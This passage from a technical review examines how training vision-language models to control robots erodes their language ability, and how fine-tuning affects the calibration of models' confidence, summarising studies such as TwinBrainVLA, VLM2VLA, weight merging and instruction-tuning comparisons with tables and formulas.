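In *PaLM-E* (2023), an early study of this loss, Driess and colleagues trained Google's PaLM language models on robot planning and general image-and-text tasks. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of the original model's performance on tests of language generation. The largest, with 562 billion, lost only 3.9%. Most of today's open VLAs are smaller than the smallest PaLM-E, so this result suggests that they would also lose much of their language ability.

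In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models on robot data and reported that their scores fell steeply on four sets of questions about images. On one of these, POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% after.

Aissi and colleagues tested PaliGemma and its two descendants on describing photographs and on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images. They scored the descriptions with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a caption shares, in the same order, with captions people wrote. Hancock and colleagues ran twelve tests on OpenVLA, which other researchers had made from the VLM Prismatic, and on ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts. One of the twelve, TextVQA, consists of questions about writing in photographs.

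| Original model | After training to act | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | Robot-trained Qwen3-VL | POPE | 88.87 | 0.04 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | π0-FAST | Captions (ROUGE-L) | 33.6 | 1.2 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | π0-FAST | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | π0.5 | Captions (ROUGE-L) | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | π0.5 | VQAv2 | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Prismatic (7B) | OpenVLA | TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 |
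| Prismatic (7B) | ECoT | TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 |

The loss extends to questions about the robot's own surroundings. When Aissi and colleagues tested the same models, PaliGemma correctly answered 44.4% of questions about the state of objects, 21.7% of those about where things were and 32.4% of those about what they looked like. π0.5 correctly answered 8.8% of the questions about object states and none of the others, though it completed about 91% of the simulated robot tasks in the same study.

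### Mixing text back in

The usual countermeasure is co-training, which mixes general image and text data into the robot data. If the text examples have weight $\lambda$, they add a term of about $-\eta\lambda\lVert g_{\text{text}}\rVert^2$ to the formula above, and this term always lowers the text error. But the text examples are a tiny sample of the model's original training data, and co-training preserves only the abilities needed for those examples.

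The results of co-training vary. Yu, Lian and colleagues mixed general questions about images with robot data in equal parts, and the scores still dropped steeply. They conclude that co-training reduces the problem without solving it. π0.5 was also co-trained, and the table shows that this helped little. MolmoAct, another co-trained VLA that Hancock and colleagues tested, scored much higher, with 57.5 on TextVQA and 58.7 on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents. But MolmoAct is more than twice the size of π0.5, and they have no scores for its original model, so we can't tell how much it lost.

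Co-training also requires choosing a ratio of robot data to general data, and Hancock and colleagues point out that finding a good one takes many expensive training runs. That an equal mix failed in one study is therefore weak evidence against co-training in general.

### What a near-zero score measures

A model can fail these tests because it no longer understands the picture or the question, or because it doesn't produce an answer that the scoring program can read. Suppose that the program counts every unreadable answer as wrong. Then

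$$\text{score}=r\times a$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that are readable and $a$ is the accuracy among those.

On a yes-or-no test, guessing gives an $a$ of about 0.5. If Qwen3-VL's 0.04% on POPE is an accuracy, and its readable answers were no worse than guesses, then $r$ was at most 0.0008, meaning that fewer than one answer in a thousand was a readable "yes" or "no". A model that had forgotten everything about images but still answered "yes" or "no" would have scored about 50%. The drop from 50% to nearly zero therefore reflects a failure to give readable answers, and how much the model still understood when it gave unreadable ones is unknown.

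Another possibility is that the POPE result is an F1 score, which researchers sometimes report. F1 depends on how many of the objects present the model finds, so a model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero, even though its accuracy is about 50%. Yu, Lian and colleagues don't say how they scored the answers.

The VQAv2 scores raise the same problem. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 25%, because "yes" is the correct answer to so many of the questions, but both VLAs in the table scored below 10%.

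Some of Hancock and colleagues' results are hard to explain as a simple loss of understanding:

- **OpenVLA on MMBench.** It scored 0 on the English version of this multiple-choice test and 43.0 on the Chinese version. Prismatic had scored 66.2 and 55.7. A model that couldn't interpret images should fail in both languages. (The 43.0 could be an error, since ECoT scored about 4 in both.)
- **MolmoAct on AI2D.** It scored 2.0 on these multiple-choice questions about diagrams, where guessing among four options gives 25. By the same calculation as before, at most 8% of its answers were readable. Yet it answered most of the questions about scanned documents correctly.
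- **π0.5 on MME.** It scored 1,061.9 on this set of yes-or-no questions. If that is the usual perception score, which has a maximum of 2,000, guessing would give about 750. So π0.5 seems to retain some ability to answer questions about images, although it scored only 0.3 on the Chinese MMBench.

The captions that Aissi and colleagues print look like a mixture of the two failures. Some of π0.5's captions repeat a single word, such as "wood" or "robot", and others are a fragment or a string of broken characters. But the words often name something in the scene, so the model recognised part of it and couldn't build a sentence. Such captions score low on ROUGE-L, which rewards matching words only when they are in the same order. If a person wrote "a pan sits on a kitchen stove", the caption "kitchen pan" scores about 22 out of 100, because its words are in the opposite order and only one of them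 counts, while "a dog sits on a kitchen stove" scores about 86.

A robot's success at tasks can be used to check for lost language ability without depending on the form of an answer. In TwinBrainVLA, Yu, Lian and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original VLM next to the copy that learns to act, and the learning copy can draw on the frozen one at every layer. With Qwen3-VL, this raised success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 64.5%. A single VLM of twice the size reached 56.3%, so the extra parameters probably don't explain the gain. When both copies could learn, success was 58.8%.

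Huang and colleagues report 480 trials for each average. If those were independent, the standard error of the difference between 64.5% and 58.8% is about 3 points, so that gap could be chance. With the smaller Qwen2.5-VL the gap was 9.4 points in the same direction, which is less likely to be chance. It suggests that robot training removes some useful understanding as well as the ability to answer in the right form. They also cite earlier work on a system called ReVLA, which found that robot training had degraded the depth information in a VLA's image encoder to nearly uniform maps, a loss that can't be explained by how the model words its answers.

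The frozen copy in TwinBrainVLA could presumably still state a confidence in words. But information flows only from the frozen copy to the learning one, so the frozen copy receives the picture and the instruction and nothing about what the controller will do. Its stated confidence could reflect how hard the task looks, but the frozen copy would have no direct information about how well this particular controller can perform the task.

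### Writing actions in ordinary language

Hancock and colleagues try to prevent the loss by making robot data look like the text that the model already knows. Their system, VLM2VLA, works as follows:

1. **Relabel the recordings.** Gemini, Google's general model, splits each recorded robot movement into subtasks such as "grasp lid handle". For each subtask, it writes a short plan in words ("mostly downward, slightly right") and copies out the movements as numbers in plain text. Relabelling the whole dataset cost about $900.
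2. **Merge tiny movements.** Consecutive movements become fewer, larger ones, because a model trained on the original recordings often predicted movements too small to matter.
3. **Fine-tune with LoRA.** Gemma 3, in its version with 12 billion parameters, learns to write these texts while its original weights stay fixed.
4. **Act in stages.** The model lists the subtasks from the first image. For each one it then writes a plan and a list of movements, which the robot carries out. Gemini checks the result and decides whether to repeat the subtask or go on.

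If $l_i$ is the subtask, $m_i$ the plan, $\bar a_i$ the list of movements, $\bar o_i$ the image and $L$ the instruction, the model learns

$$p(\bar a_i,m_i,l_i\mid \bar o_i,L)=p(l_i\mid \bar o_i,L)\;p(m_i\mid l_i,\bar o_i)\;p(\bar a_i\mid m_i,l_i,\bar o_i)$$

and every factor on the right is a probability of ordinary text.

The model kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of the twelve tests. The score fell from 68.9 to 64.9 on TextVQA and from 76.9 to 68.5 on the English MMBench. It rose on three tests, including one about charts.

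It is less clear that the wording of the actions preserved these abilities. Hancock and colleagues trained a second version with the digits replaced by Gemma's ten least likely tokens. It kept its language ability about equally well (64.2 on TextVQA and 70.9 on the English MMBench), and they accept that LoRA is probably the main reason. However, this version still wrote its subtasks and plans in English. A version that writes its actions in words but trains all its weights would also help separate the effect of wording from that of LoRA, but they don't report one.

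The wording did affect the robot's performance. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of the Pokémon character Ash Ketchum, the version with ordinary digits succeeded 60% of the time and the version with rare tokens 30%. So a model can retain knowledge and show it when answering questions, but still use it poorly when acting. An agent that sounds well informed about a task may not be able to do it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on its stated confidence.

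VLM2VLA is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements, and it moves the gripper without rotating it. It shows that a model can learn simple robot tasks and keep most of its language ability, but it doesn't show that a model can do so while learning the faster and more dexterous control that VLAs such as π0.5 aim for.

### Merging the original weights back in

Aissi and colleagues start from a VLA that has already lost its language and combine its weights with those of the original VLM. A simple average doesn't work. With 30% of π0-FAST's weight change and 70% of the original model, captioning recovered to 14.6, and the robot failed at every task. Their method treats different parts of the weight change differently:

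1. **Subtract.** For each layer, take the difference between the two models' weights, $\Delta=\theta_{\text{VLA}}-\theta_{\text{VLM}}$. This is everything that training to act changed in that layer.
2. **Split.** Singular value decomposition writes this difference as a sum of simple components, $\Delta=\sum_k\sigma_k\mathbf u_k\mathbf v_k^\top$. The number $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, and the largest come first.
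3. **Weight each component.** Give every component a coefficient $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 and add the weighted components to the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k\alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,\mathbf u_k\mathbf v_k^\top$$

4. **Learn the coefficients.** Training adjusts only the $\alpha_k$. It rewards the merged model for reproducing PaliGemma's descriptions of 5,000 robot scenes and the VLA's actions in them. It also penalises the merged model when its output probabilities depart from those of either source.

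Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 gives the VLA. Learning the coefficients, of which there are about 380,000, took three hours on one processor. The robot column below shows the average success rate over three sets of simulated tasks.

| Model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | VQAv2 | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91% |
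| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per layer | 28.1 | 38.2 | 4% |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per component | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90% |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80% |
| π0-FAST merged, one coefficient per component | 18.6 | 28.9 | 71% |

The merged π0.5 recovers most of PaliGemma's captioning ability and nearly all of its question-answering ability, with almost no loss in robot performance. It recovers less on questions about the robot's surroundings, scoring 32.3%, 17.3% and 19.5% against PaliGemma's 44.4%, 21.7% and 32.4%. But on three harder kitchen tasks, the merged model succeeded less often than π0.5 (65%, 49% and 21%, against 71%, 58% and 25%). π0-FAST recovers less on every measure, which Aissi and colleagues think is because it uses the same output layer for words and actions.

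The learned coefficients suggest that the damage to language lies in the largest changes made by robot training. For π0.5, the average $\alpha_k$ was zero for the 200 largest components and rose to around 0.8 among much smaller ones. The merged model therefore discards the largest changes and keeps many small ones, yet it still controls the robot. If this holds beyond a few simulated tasks, most of the language loss can be avoided when a model learns to act.

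Aissi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from an experiment in which they kept only the largest components. With 16 per layer, the captions had fully recovered and the robot never succeeded, and it took 1,024 components to bring robot success above 90%. This is weaker evidence than the coefficients. A model that keeps only 16 components is almost identical to PaliGemma, so it is bound to write good captions. (With four components the captions were poor, which is odd, because the method could have set all four coefficients to zero and got PaliGemma back.)

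Merging doesn't show how much knowledge π0.5 retained after robot training, because the recovered ability comes at least partly from PaliGemma's own weights, which the method adds back. A successful merge would look much the same whether the training had erased the knowledge or only blocked its expression.

In MAPS, Huang and colleagues instead limit how far each part of the model may drift from its original weights during training. They hold the early vision layers closest and let the language layers move most freely. They report gains in robot success of up to 30%, including on unfamiliar tasks. But the method protects language least, so a VLA that generalises well after this training may still be unable to answer a question.

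### Resistance to forgetting earlier robot tasks

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested whether VLAs trained on ten robot tasks, one after another, could still do the earlier ones. It didn't test language, so its results don't contradict these measurements, although its title seems to. One of the models, π0, had already been through extensive robot training before the first of the ten tasks, so any damage that this training did to its language came before the experiment.

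The resistance to forgetting also depends on replay, which means mixing some examples from earlier tasks into later training. On one set of tasks, π0's success at an earlier task fell by an average of 70 percentage points without replay. With 20% of the earlier data kept, it didn't fall. With 2%, the average loss across the benchmarks was 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything.

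Replay is the same idea as co-training, but it worked much better here than co-training did for Yu, Lian and colleagues. One likely reason is that the replayed examples came from the tasks the robot was later tested on. No small sample can similarly cover the vast range of text and images from which a general model learned its language.

The researchers also retrained π0 on tasks it seemed to have forgotten. It regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small model without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. So π0 had kept much of what it needed for these tasks even when its success rate had collapsed.

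A model trained to act could also keep language ability that its answers no longer show. If π0.5 relearned to answer questions from a few hundred examples, much faster than a model that had never learned to, its low VQAv2 score would mostly reflect a failure to express ability it still had. Neither Aissi and colleagues nor Yu, Lian and colleagues tried retraining a model this way.

### What this implies for text planners

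MineLLM and STEVE are quite unlike these VLAs because they learned to write text about Minecraft, using LoRA. The closest comparison is VLM2VLA, which also learned to write text using LoRA and is about the same size. That comparison suggests the two Minecraft models lost perhaps a tenth of their general ability, not nearly all of it. This is a rough guess, since they started from older models and learned from different data.

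Training on text isn't enough to protect a model's language ability. ECoT learned to write its reasoning in English before each action, yet it scored close to zero on ten of the twelve tests. Its training updated all the weights and used action tokens as well as words. The smallest PaLM-E is clearer evidence, because it wrote its plans as text and was about the size of MineLLM, but still lost most of its language generation. Its training also updated all the weights. The use of LoRA is therefore an important reason to think that MineLLM and STEVE lost little language ability.

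Studies of text agents also suggest that a model can learn to act without losing general ability. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, the model from which STEVE was made, on a mixture of general instructions and records of agents using websites, databases and other software. They report that the models became better agents and kept their general ability. In *Agent-FLAN* (2024), Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on agent data and found that its general ability improved slightly. Both studies used training mixtures designed to avoid forgetting, whereas STEVE's examples were all about Minecraft, so they are better evidence that a text planner can keep its language ability than that STEVE did.

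A VLA that answers every question with "wood wood wood" can't state a confidence at all, and a supervisor would notice at once. MineLLM and STEVE could still state a useful confidence with the right prompts, so they must have lost much less language ability than π0.5 or OpenVLA, if they lost any.

None of the tests on VLAs could detect a loss that left a model fluent but made its stated confidence less informative. Aissi et al., Yu, Lian et al. and Hancock et al. scored answers and captions, and none reports asking a model how confident it was. A model could keep 85% of its score on questions about images and still become better or worse at judging how likely it is to succeed.

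Hancock and colleagues tried something close to this. They gave VLM2VLA extra training examples that showed whether the robot had completed a subtask, hoping that the model could check its own work. It couldn't do so reliably, so the system uses Gemini for that step. They don't report whether Gemma could do it before the robot training, so the model may never have had this skill.

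## What fine-tuning does to confidence when language ability stays intact

Developers of open language models often publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer questions and follow requests. The tuned version writes at least as fluently, so a loss of language ability can't explain any drop in the accuracy of its confidence. Researchers can use these pairs to make the before-and-after comparison that Yu, Shah and colleagues didn't make for MineLLM and STEVE, although the models in these pairs answer questions instead of playing Minecraft. Most of the comparisons use token probabilities, and only a few ask the model to state its confidence.

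### Human feedback and token probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's base models multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated, so answers with a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probabilities looked badly calibrated. But raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired them. Temperature $T$ makes a set of probabilities less extreme:

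$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options and a temperature of $T=2.5$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.90 becomes 0.71. The order of the two probabilities stays the same. If this rescaling is enough to restore calibration, training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence, and the model still had much of its information about which answers were likely to be right.

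OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is a standard reference for the claim that instruction tuning and human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites it for this claim.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models start out calibrated. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 60% of the time. Training on text penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct text. Lowering the probability to 0.6, the true rate, reduces the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. They argue that a long training run is likely to make improvements this simple. Reinforcement learning doesn't create the same pressure, because it rewards a model for always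 giving the likelier answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by asking each question repeatedly, grouping the answers by meaning and treating the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on short answers, but instruction-tuned models often weren't. Among related versions of the open model Mistral-7B, the one trained on people's preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better. This matters for MineLLM and STEVE because both learned from example answers rather than preferences.

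The theory also applies only if a model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing, which agents may be unable to do. Base models also became poorly calibrated when they used chain-of-thought reasoning, presumably because the answer then depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. The outcome of a Minecraft episode depends on hundreds of steps that haven't happened yet, so the theory gives little reason to expect even an untuned model to be well calibrated at the start.

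### What chatbots state in words

Tian and colleagues found that human feedback generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. For several models that had already had this training, they then compared each model's stated confidence with how often it repeated its answer over ten samples. The table gives some of the ECEs for two sets of general-knowledge questions. TruthfulQA is the harder set because it targets common misconceptions.

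| Model | Questions | Repeated answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

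Stated confidence is better calibrated in every row, though not for every model tested. On science questions, an early version of Claude had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.265 when it stated its confidence, but 0.216 when its confidence was measured by how often it repeated an answer. So damage to a model's token probabilities doesn't necessarily affect its stated confidence to the same degree. But the base models weren't asked to state a confidence, so the results don't show whether human feedback made stated confidence better or worse.

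Some of GPT-4V's lead over STEVE in the Minecraft comparison could predate STEVE's fine-tuning. STEVE came from Llama 2, whose chat version generally stated less well-calibrated confidence than the closed models it was compared with, and was worse at ranking its correct answers first. For the science questions, accuracy was plotted against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. The area under that curve was 0.843 for GPT-4 and 0.648 for Llama 2. Part of that gap reflects GPT-4's higher accuracy, but GPT-4 had an advantage even over a much larger Llama 2 than STEVE's, and neither model had been trained on Minecraft.

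### Six models before and after instruction tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked base models to state their confidence. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to test the base and tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each tuned model both with a plain prompt and with its chat template, which divides a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's.

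The first measure of confidence was the token probabilities of the answer letters. With the plain prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Using the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

They then showed the model each of the four options as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right. One method, P(True), uses the token probability of "true". The others ask for a percentage or for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". These are the average ECEs over the six models:

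| Confidence signal | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The stated percentages got worse in all six models. Exactly one option in four is right whichever model is answering, so the tuned models must have stated less accurate numbers. A change in the success rate can't explain the result here, though it might in the Minecraft study.

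However, this test measures confidence in answers that the model may never have chosen. A model that gives 85% confidence to each of four options has an ECE of 0.60, even if it would have picked the right one when asked to choose. Tuned models came close to doing this. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, its confidence in the four added up to an average of between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, instead of 100%. At least part of the decline is therefore in the ability to reject wrong answers. Tian and colleagues asked models about answers they had chosen themselves, which is probably why stated confidence looks better than token probability in that study and much worse in these results.

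Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average Brier score of the stated percentages rose from 0.34 in the base models to 0.55 in the tuned models with the chat template. A model that stated 25% every time would score 0.19, which is better than even the base models' average. They also saw no clear separation between the confidence given to right and wrong answers, though they don't report AUROC.

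### Overconfidence in one's own answers

The same researchers suspected that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own, so they showed tuned models identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and stated phrases, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. For percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in the largest Llama to 35 in the larger Qwen3. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems, in questions without listed options and in GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, where the difference was 11 points.

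Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, should have the opposite effect and make them more confident in the user's answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest moving the answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence. The self-intervention prompt in the Minecraft study does something similar, and it lowered ECE for all three models. This isn't strong evidence that moving the answer helps, because the other prompts lowered ECE too.

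An agent may be more exposed to this bias than a chatbot answering one question, because by the middle of an episode its own plans and actions can make up most of its context. None of these studies tested whether an agent's confidence rises as that record grows.

### Rewards that discourage doubt

Human feedback could also teach a model not to express uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and answers with an expression of doubt scored −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to leave out expressions of both certainty and doubt.

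In the same work, models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at the maximum temperature setting. So raising the temperature, which corrected token probabilities for Kadavath and colleagues, doesn't correct the confidence models express in words.

Training on human feedback may harm stated confidence, but that can't explain why GPT-4V did better than the fine-tuned Minecraft models. The Minecraft training used no human feedback, while Tian and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on it. Any such harm should therefore have put GPT-4V at a disadvantage.

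### Supervised fine-tuning can help or harm

The training of MineLLM and STEVE was closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the effect of supervised fine-tuning on six text models doing English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and school mathematics. It tested twelve confidence scores, giving 216 combinations of score, task and model. All twelve scores come from token probabilities or agreement between repeated outputs, not from confidence the models stated in words.

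The study calls its measure calibration, but it is closer to AUROC, because it depends only on how the score ranks the outputs. One discards the outputs in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under that curve with two reference cases:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

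The oracle discards the worst outputs first and has a PRR of 1. Discarding at random gives 0, and a negative value means that the confidence score is worse than random. For example, suppose four answers, in order of rising confidence, are wrong, right, wrong and right. Discarding the least confident answer each time changes the average quality of the rest from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.5, then 1. This ranking has a PRR of about 0.57 and an AUROC of 0.75.

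PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104. Forty-three of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant. In a run of ten epochs (passes through the training data), PRR dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The study concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether fine-tuning will help or harm.

The near-even split may be an artefact, though. Two of the twelve scores are the average probability of the tokens and their average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A confident model has high probability and low entropy, so the two scores should improve and worsen together once entropy's sign is reversed. In the study's results, they move in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts in all 18 combinations of task and model. For BART on question answering, one changes by +0.626 and the other by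 −0.638. On a separate test, their AUROCs add up to about 1 for every model. It looks as if the study scored high entropy as high confidence. If it did, the same change in a model can count as an improvement on one score and a decline on the other.

Average token probability doesn't have this problem. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six models on question answering, and fell in five, four of them in mathematics. These results could overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the models weren't really attempting the task beforehand. Between the first epoch and the last, 110 of the 216 combinations got worse, but only two of those declines were significant.

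*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found similarly mixed results in vision-language models, though it seems to have measured confidence from answer probabilities. It compared LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on several sets of image questions. Calibration got worse on some sets but improved on more. LLaVA-1.5 is closely related to MineLLM, since both connect Vicuna to an image encoder, so this is some evidence against assuming that MineLLM's training must have harmed its calibration.

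### Training on what the model already knows

Whether supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence may depend on how much of the training data is new to the model. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could already answer them. They built six training sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown questions, fine-tuned the model on each, and measured its confidence from its answer probabilities.

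Models fine-tuned on more familiar data were worse calibrated, both on held-out questions from the same source and on two other tests. When the training data contained only familiar questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept going up. When it contained only unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

The $-\log p$ penalty explains how this can happen. Once a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, raising that to 0.99 doesn't make the answer any more correct, but it cuts the penalty from 0.22 to 0.01, so training continues to reward it. If the model becomes more confident in general, it will also be more confident when it is wrong.

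Stated confidence also got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After 600 steps, the model trained on familiar questions had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the one trained on unfamiliar questions. The model trained on familiar questions had an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

Removing the familiar questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. Taking out a quarter of them improved it on one set of questions and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues kept them and penalized high confidence only on examples the model already found easy. On the science questions, this reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%. When they applied the penalty to every example, accuracy fell.

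Fine-tuning with LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and seems to protect its language ability, but the model can still be overconfident, even when it does well on the task. Across five sets of questions, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning resulted in expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.095 and 0.205, with accuracies from 78% to 90%.

STEVE may well have had this problem. Llama 2 answered Minecraft questions fairly well before any Minecraft training, so it could probably already give many of the answers in STEVE's first training stage. Motor commands are almost entirely new to a VLA, so this mechanism should matter less there until the model has learned the demonstrations well. Both predictions are based on question answering, and Wang and colleagues did not test stated confidence or agents.

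### Demonstrations without failures

Imitation may also cause overconfidence because the training data shows only the action the demonstrator took in each situation, so the model's penalty is lowest when it gives that action a probability of 1. *Confident in a Confidence Score* cites earlier work finding that supervised fine-tuning concentrates probability on a single target output in this way. In its own experiments, average token probability tended to rise from epoch to epoch whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 on question answering, confidence rose on 53% of answers between one epoch and the next, but only 8% of answers rose in both confidence and quality.

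If all the demonstrations succeed, the training data also contains no situation in which the model's own plan has failed, and so no example where low confidence would be the right response. None of these studies tests this argument by training one model with failures in its data and another without them. Two points also count against it. Demonstrators who make different choices in the same situation keep the model from becoming certain of any one action. And ordinary demonstrations contain no stated confidence, so they don't directly teach a model to state high confidence.

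### Reinforcement learning changes how the agent works

Some systems use a separate program, called a confidence estimator, instead of asking the model for its confidence. The estimator learns from past attempts to predict whether a new one will succeed. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimators still work after the agent is trained further. Their agent was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that learned by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine. They fitted estimators to the base model's trajectories (its sequences of reasoning and searches) and then applied them to the trained agent.

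| Estimator | What it relies on | AUROC: base model | AUROC: after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Internal activations under small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Statistics of the whole trajectory | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement between the base and trained models | 0.659 | 0.656 |
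| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has enough information to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

HTC comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, by Zhang, Xiong and Wu. The four estimators that learned from trajectory details lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC, and CCPS was no better than guessing.

To find the cause, Ren and colleagues removed the differences between the two models one at a time. They gave the trained agent the base model's search results, then kept only the questions on which both models gave the same final answer. CCPS and the two versions of MICE still did worse on the trained agent than on the base model. Replacing the trained agent's reasoning with the base model's recovered 45% and 52% of the remaining loss for the two versions of MICE, but only 11% for CCPS. The change in reasoning therefore explains only part of the failure.

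The estimators failed because they had learned from the model as it was before training, so their failure doesn't show that the agent had become worse at judging itself. P(Sufficient), the closest of the six to a self-assessment, improved, although none of the six is a confidence that the agent states in words. Ren and colleagues also stopped the agent just before its final answer and sampled five short answers from that point. The more these agreed, the more likely the answer was to be right, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after training.

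Anyone who trains a robot further would therefore have to recheck its confidence estimator, even if the robot now succeeds more often. This too is an inference, because Ren and colleagues tested only text agents that answer questions. Probes fitted to the model after the further training may still detect an internal signal of its uncertainty.

### What applies to models trained to act

| Proposed cause | Tested in text models? | Application to embodied agents |
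|---|---|---|
| Human feedback concentrates probability on preferred answers | Yes, mostly with token probabilities | Doesn't describe the Minecraft training of MineLLM or STEVE |
| Models trust their own answers too much | Yes, with stated confidence and token probabilities | Inferred; long episodes could make it worse |
| Familiar training data raises confidence | Yes, with token probabilities | Inferred; more likely for text planners than for VLAs |
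| Demonstrations contain no failures | Not in isolation | Inferred |
| Reinforcement learning changes trajectories | Yes, with separate estimators | Inferred for robots and game agents |

Fine-tuning can make stated confidence less accurate even when the model keeps its language ability. The tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answered more questions correctly than their base versions, but their stated percentages were worse in all six cases. So Yu, Shah and colleagues' explanation isn't the only possible one, and it isn't clearly the best one for models like MineLLM and STEVE, which probably kept most of their language ability. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can also improve stated confidence when the model is trained on examples of accurate confidence.

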